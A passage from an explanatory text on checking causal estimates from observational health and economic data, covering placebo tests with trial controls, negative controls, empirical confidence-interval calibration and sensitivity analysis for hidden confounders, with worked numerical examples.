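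The tests are more useful for detecting when a method predicts differences in effect between patients where none exist. On ACTG 175, the DR-learner's average prediction was nearly right, and 87% of its squared error came from these false differences. But because all three trials were randomized, the tests couldn't show whether any method removes confounding.

### A trial's controls as the treated group

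Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd reanalysed the job-training data in 2005 with a placebo that includes confounding. They put the trial's control group in place of the trainees and compared it with the survey respondents, so the correct estimate is zero. In Dehejia and Wahba's version of the data, the raw comparison gives −$10,292 with the CPS respondents and −$16,999 with the PSID respondents. An estimator should bring both figures to zero.

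The true effect is also zero in every subgroup. If the adjusted estimate is −$3,000 for the youngest controls, the estimator has understated their earnings relative to similar outsiders by that amount, apart from sampling error. The placebo doesn't test how well a model predicts outcomes for people who receive training, because nobody in the comparison was trained.

Bach and colleagues report Smith and Todd's view that a difference-in-differences analysis should account for fixed differences between trainees and people outside the training program. The method compares changes in earnings, which removes any gap that stays the same over time.

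### Negative controls from subject knowledge

Without a trial or earlier measurements, an analyst can look for an outcome that the treatment can't affect. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) describes a study of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. A vaccine is thought not to affect infection during the first ten days after vaccination, so a method that estimates a protective effect in that period must be biased. The analyst can also keep the outcome and replace the treatment with an exposure that can't affect it.

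A valid negative control must have no causal link between exposure and outcome, and it must share the sources of bias in the comparison of interest. Marc Lipsitch and co-authors set out these two conditions in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates them.

World B shows why the second condition matters. In that world, a useless drug goes to 80% of the patients with a hidden healthy trait and 20% of the others. If 5% of patients with the trait break a bone in the following year, compared with 15% of those without it, the fracture rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% among treated patients and 13% among untreated ones. The drug can't prevent fractures, so the six-point gap reveals the confounding. The gap is the same in World C, where the drug does harm, so the hospital can't use the check to learn how far off its estimate is. If the trait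 affected the disease but not the bones, the fracture rates would be equal and the check would pass in both worlds.

A check can also pass because the study is too small. With 100 patients in each group, the six-point gap has a standard error of about four points, so the hospital would usually miss it. Bots and colleagues add that two opposite biases can cancel. They cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

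A failed check may also reflect a bias that affects only the control. For instance, patients on a new drug may see their doctor more often, so their minor conditions are recorded more often but their deaths are not. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a biased control doesn't imply confounding in the main analysis, and that an unbiased one doesn't rule it out.

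### Empirical calibration

A study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis included three negative controls: a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy. Two of them had statistically significant associations with multiple sclerosis. In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) consider three possible interpretations: the whole study is invalid, only effects larger than those estimated for the controls are believable, or the two associations arose by chance. They propose using dozens of controls to measure how widely the errors vary.

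1. Choose outcomes that the treatment can't affect, or exposures that can't affect the outcome, and run the same analysis on each. In 2018, Schuemie and colleagues used 50 per study and thought that 30 might be enough.
2. Fit a bell curve to the errors, allowing for each estimate's own sampling error. The curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ. It describes the systematic error, the part that would remain even if every study were infinitely large.
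3. Subtract μ from the estimate of interest θ̂ and widen its interval. If s is the usual standard error, the new 95% interval is

θ̂ − μ ± 1.96 × √(σ² + s²).

When the results are ratios, the calculation uses their logarithms, so that a ratio of 1, which means no effect, becomes 0.

Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, applied the method to American health records. They matched 399,615 patients who had a recorded stress diagnosis with the same number who didn't, and the two groups were almost identical on the matched covariates. Patients with a stress diagnosis developed the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa at 1.20 times the rate of the others, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.27. But 10 of 22 negative control outcomes, such as ingrowing nails, also showed significant differences. The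 researchers added most of these controls after peer review.

The 22 estimates had a centre of 1.02 and a σ of about 0.075 on the log scale, while s for the skin disease was only about 0.030. Calibration therefore moved the skin disease estimate to 1.17 and widened its interval to between 1.00 and 1.37. None of the controls was significant after calibration. More patients would reduce s but not σ, so even with unlimited patients the interval would extend about 16% in either direction. The association with depression, which stress was expected to raise, remained strong after calibration, with the ratio falling only from 2.38 to 2.32.

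In 2014, Schuemie and colleagues had found much larger errors when they replicated three analyses of drug side effects. One was a case–control study, which compares earlier drug use among people with and without a condition. It linked the antidepressant sertraline to stomach and intestinal bleeding, with an odds ratio of 2.2 and a p-value below 0.001. They ran the same analysis on 46 drugs that are not believed to cause such bleeding, and 33 of them appeared significantly harmful. The typical odds ratio for these drugs was about 2.5, so sertraline looked no worse than they did, and its calibrated p-value was 0.71. The link between the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury, with an odds ratio of 4.0, remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

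The 2018 study examined intervals. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value for the negative controls.

| Replicated analysis | How it dealt with confounding | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blood thinners and bleeding | No adjustment | 47% | 98% |
| Two blood thinners and bleeding | Propensity score matching | 88% | 94% |
| Antidepressants and bleeding | Matching on age, sex and medical practice | 30% | 96% |
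| Antidepressants and bleeding | Comparing each person's time on and off the drug | 60% | 92% |

The figures before calibration are useful on their own, because they let us compare study designs on real data with real confounding. Schuemie and colleagues also left out one control at a time, fitted the error curve to the others and checked the interval for the control left out. Coverage was again close to 95%. This works like an ordinary held-out test, except that each test case is a research question with a known answer rather than a patient.

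The errors may be larger or smaller when the drug has an effect. To allow for this, the 2018 method also uses synthetic positive controls. If n patients on a drug developed ingrowing nails, adding n simulated cases doubles the risk, so the correct ratio becomes 2. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the systematic error, because the simulated cases follow only the recorded covariates.

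The calibrated interval is valid only if the bias in the question of interest resembles a random draw from the biases in the controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested calibration on simulated data. Calibration improved coverage under most kinds of bias and worked best against unmeasured confounding, but it didn't consistently bring the estimate closer to the truth. When the controls didn't share the bias, coverage improved only slightly. Wider intervals also cause analysts to miss more real effects.

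### Hypotheses or findings

Tjandra and colleagues conclude that results from observational health data should count as hypotheses, even when they pass a check with a made-up treatment, pass negative controls and are stable across modelling approaches. A passed check shows only that one kind of bias was small for one outcome, and a check with a true effect of zero can't measure how well a model recovers effects that vary between patients. Researchers can then choose which results to test in trials, or compare the results with known biological mechanisms.

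The rule may be too strict where researchers have measured a method's bias many times, as Chetty and colleagues did with 37 training trials. It also doesn't help someone who must decide before any trial exists. That person needs to know how much hidden confounding the result could withstand.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis answers this by assuming that a hidden confounder exists and calculating how strong it must be to overturn the result. In the hospital's records, 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recovered. Suppose that the drug does nothing, half the patients have an unrecorded trait, and doctors treat a share p of the patients who have it and 1 − p of those who don't. Then a share p of treated patients have the trait, compared with 1 − p of untreated patients. If the trait raises the chance of recovery by d, the recovery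 rates in the two groups differ by

(2p − 1) × d.

The table shows the d that would produce the whole observed difference of 0.2.

| Share treated among patients with the trait | Odds of treatment with the trait | Necessary increase in recovery from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 100 points |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 50 points |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 33 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 25 points |

World B is the row with odds of 4 to 1. A trait with odds below 1.5 to 1 couldn't explain the difference even if it completely determined who recovers, and a trait that raises recovery by less than 20 points couldn't explain it even if it completely determined who gets the drug. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a similar argument in 1959 against the idea that a hidden trait explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers have nine times the risk, the trait would have to be at least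 nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

Real analyses have covariates and less convenient numbers, so Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed in 2020 to describe the hidden confounder by how much it explains. R²_W is the share of the variation in treatment that it would explain after the recorded covariates, and R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome that it would explain after the covariates and the treatment. In a linear regression, the size of the bias is

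(s_Y / s_W) × √(R²_Y × R²_W / (1 − R²_W)),

where s_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained, and s_W is the standard deviation of treatment that the covariates leave unexplained. In the hospital's records, s_Y is 0.49 and s_W is 0.5. The trait in World B explains 36% of the variation in treatment but only 7.4% of the remaining variation in recovery, and the formula gives a bias of 0.2, the whole estimated effect.

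The robustness value, here 18%, is the share of the variation in both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. Bach and colleagues extend this approach to difference-in-differences with machine-learning models. In their simulations, intervals that allowed for the confounder had close to the intended coverage when the analyst knew the confounder's strength.

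The same reasoning applies to a result of no effect. Curman and colleagues found almost no association between stress and atopic dermatitis, with a ratio of 1.02. Unrecorded stress in the comparison group could have hidden a real association, but to hide a true ratio of 1.30, 91% of that group would need to have had serious stress that no doctor recorded.

A robustness value of 18% is hard to interpret without some idea of how strong a hidden confounder is likely to be. The strongest recorded covariate can serve as a benchmark. Suppose that disease severity explains 10% of the variation in treatment and 5% of the variation in recovery in similar records. A hidden trait of the same strength would create a bias of about 0.07, so an estimate of 0.2 would fall to 0.13 but stay positive.

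When a difference-in-differences study fails a check on earlier periods, the size of the failure can help set how much divergence to allow for after treatment. According to Bach and colleagues, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth let the trends diverge after treatment by up to a chosen multiple of the largest divergence before it. Suppose the groups' trends never differed by more than 0.5 points between consecutive earlier periods, and the estimated effect one period after treatment is 2 points. Ignoring sampling error, the divergence after treatment would have to be at least four times as large as any earlier one to explain the estimate.

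These yardsticks depend on the recorded data being a fair guide to what is missing. In the Facebook advertising study, comparing the missing bidding information with the recorded covariates could easily have made that information look too weak to matter.
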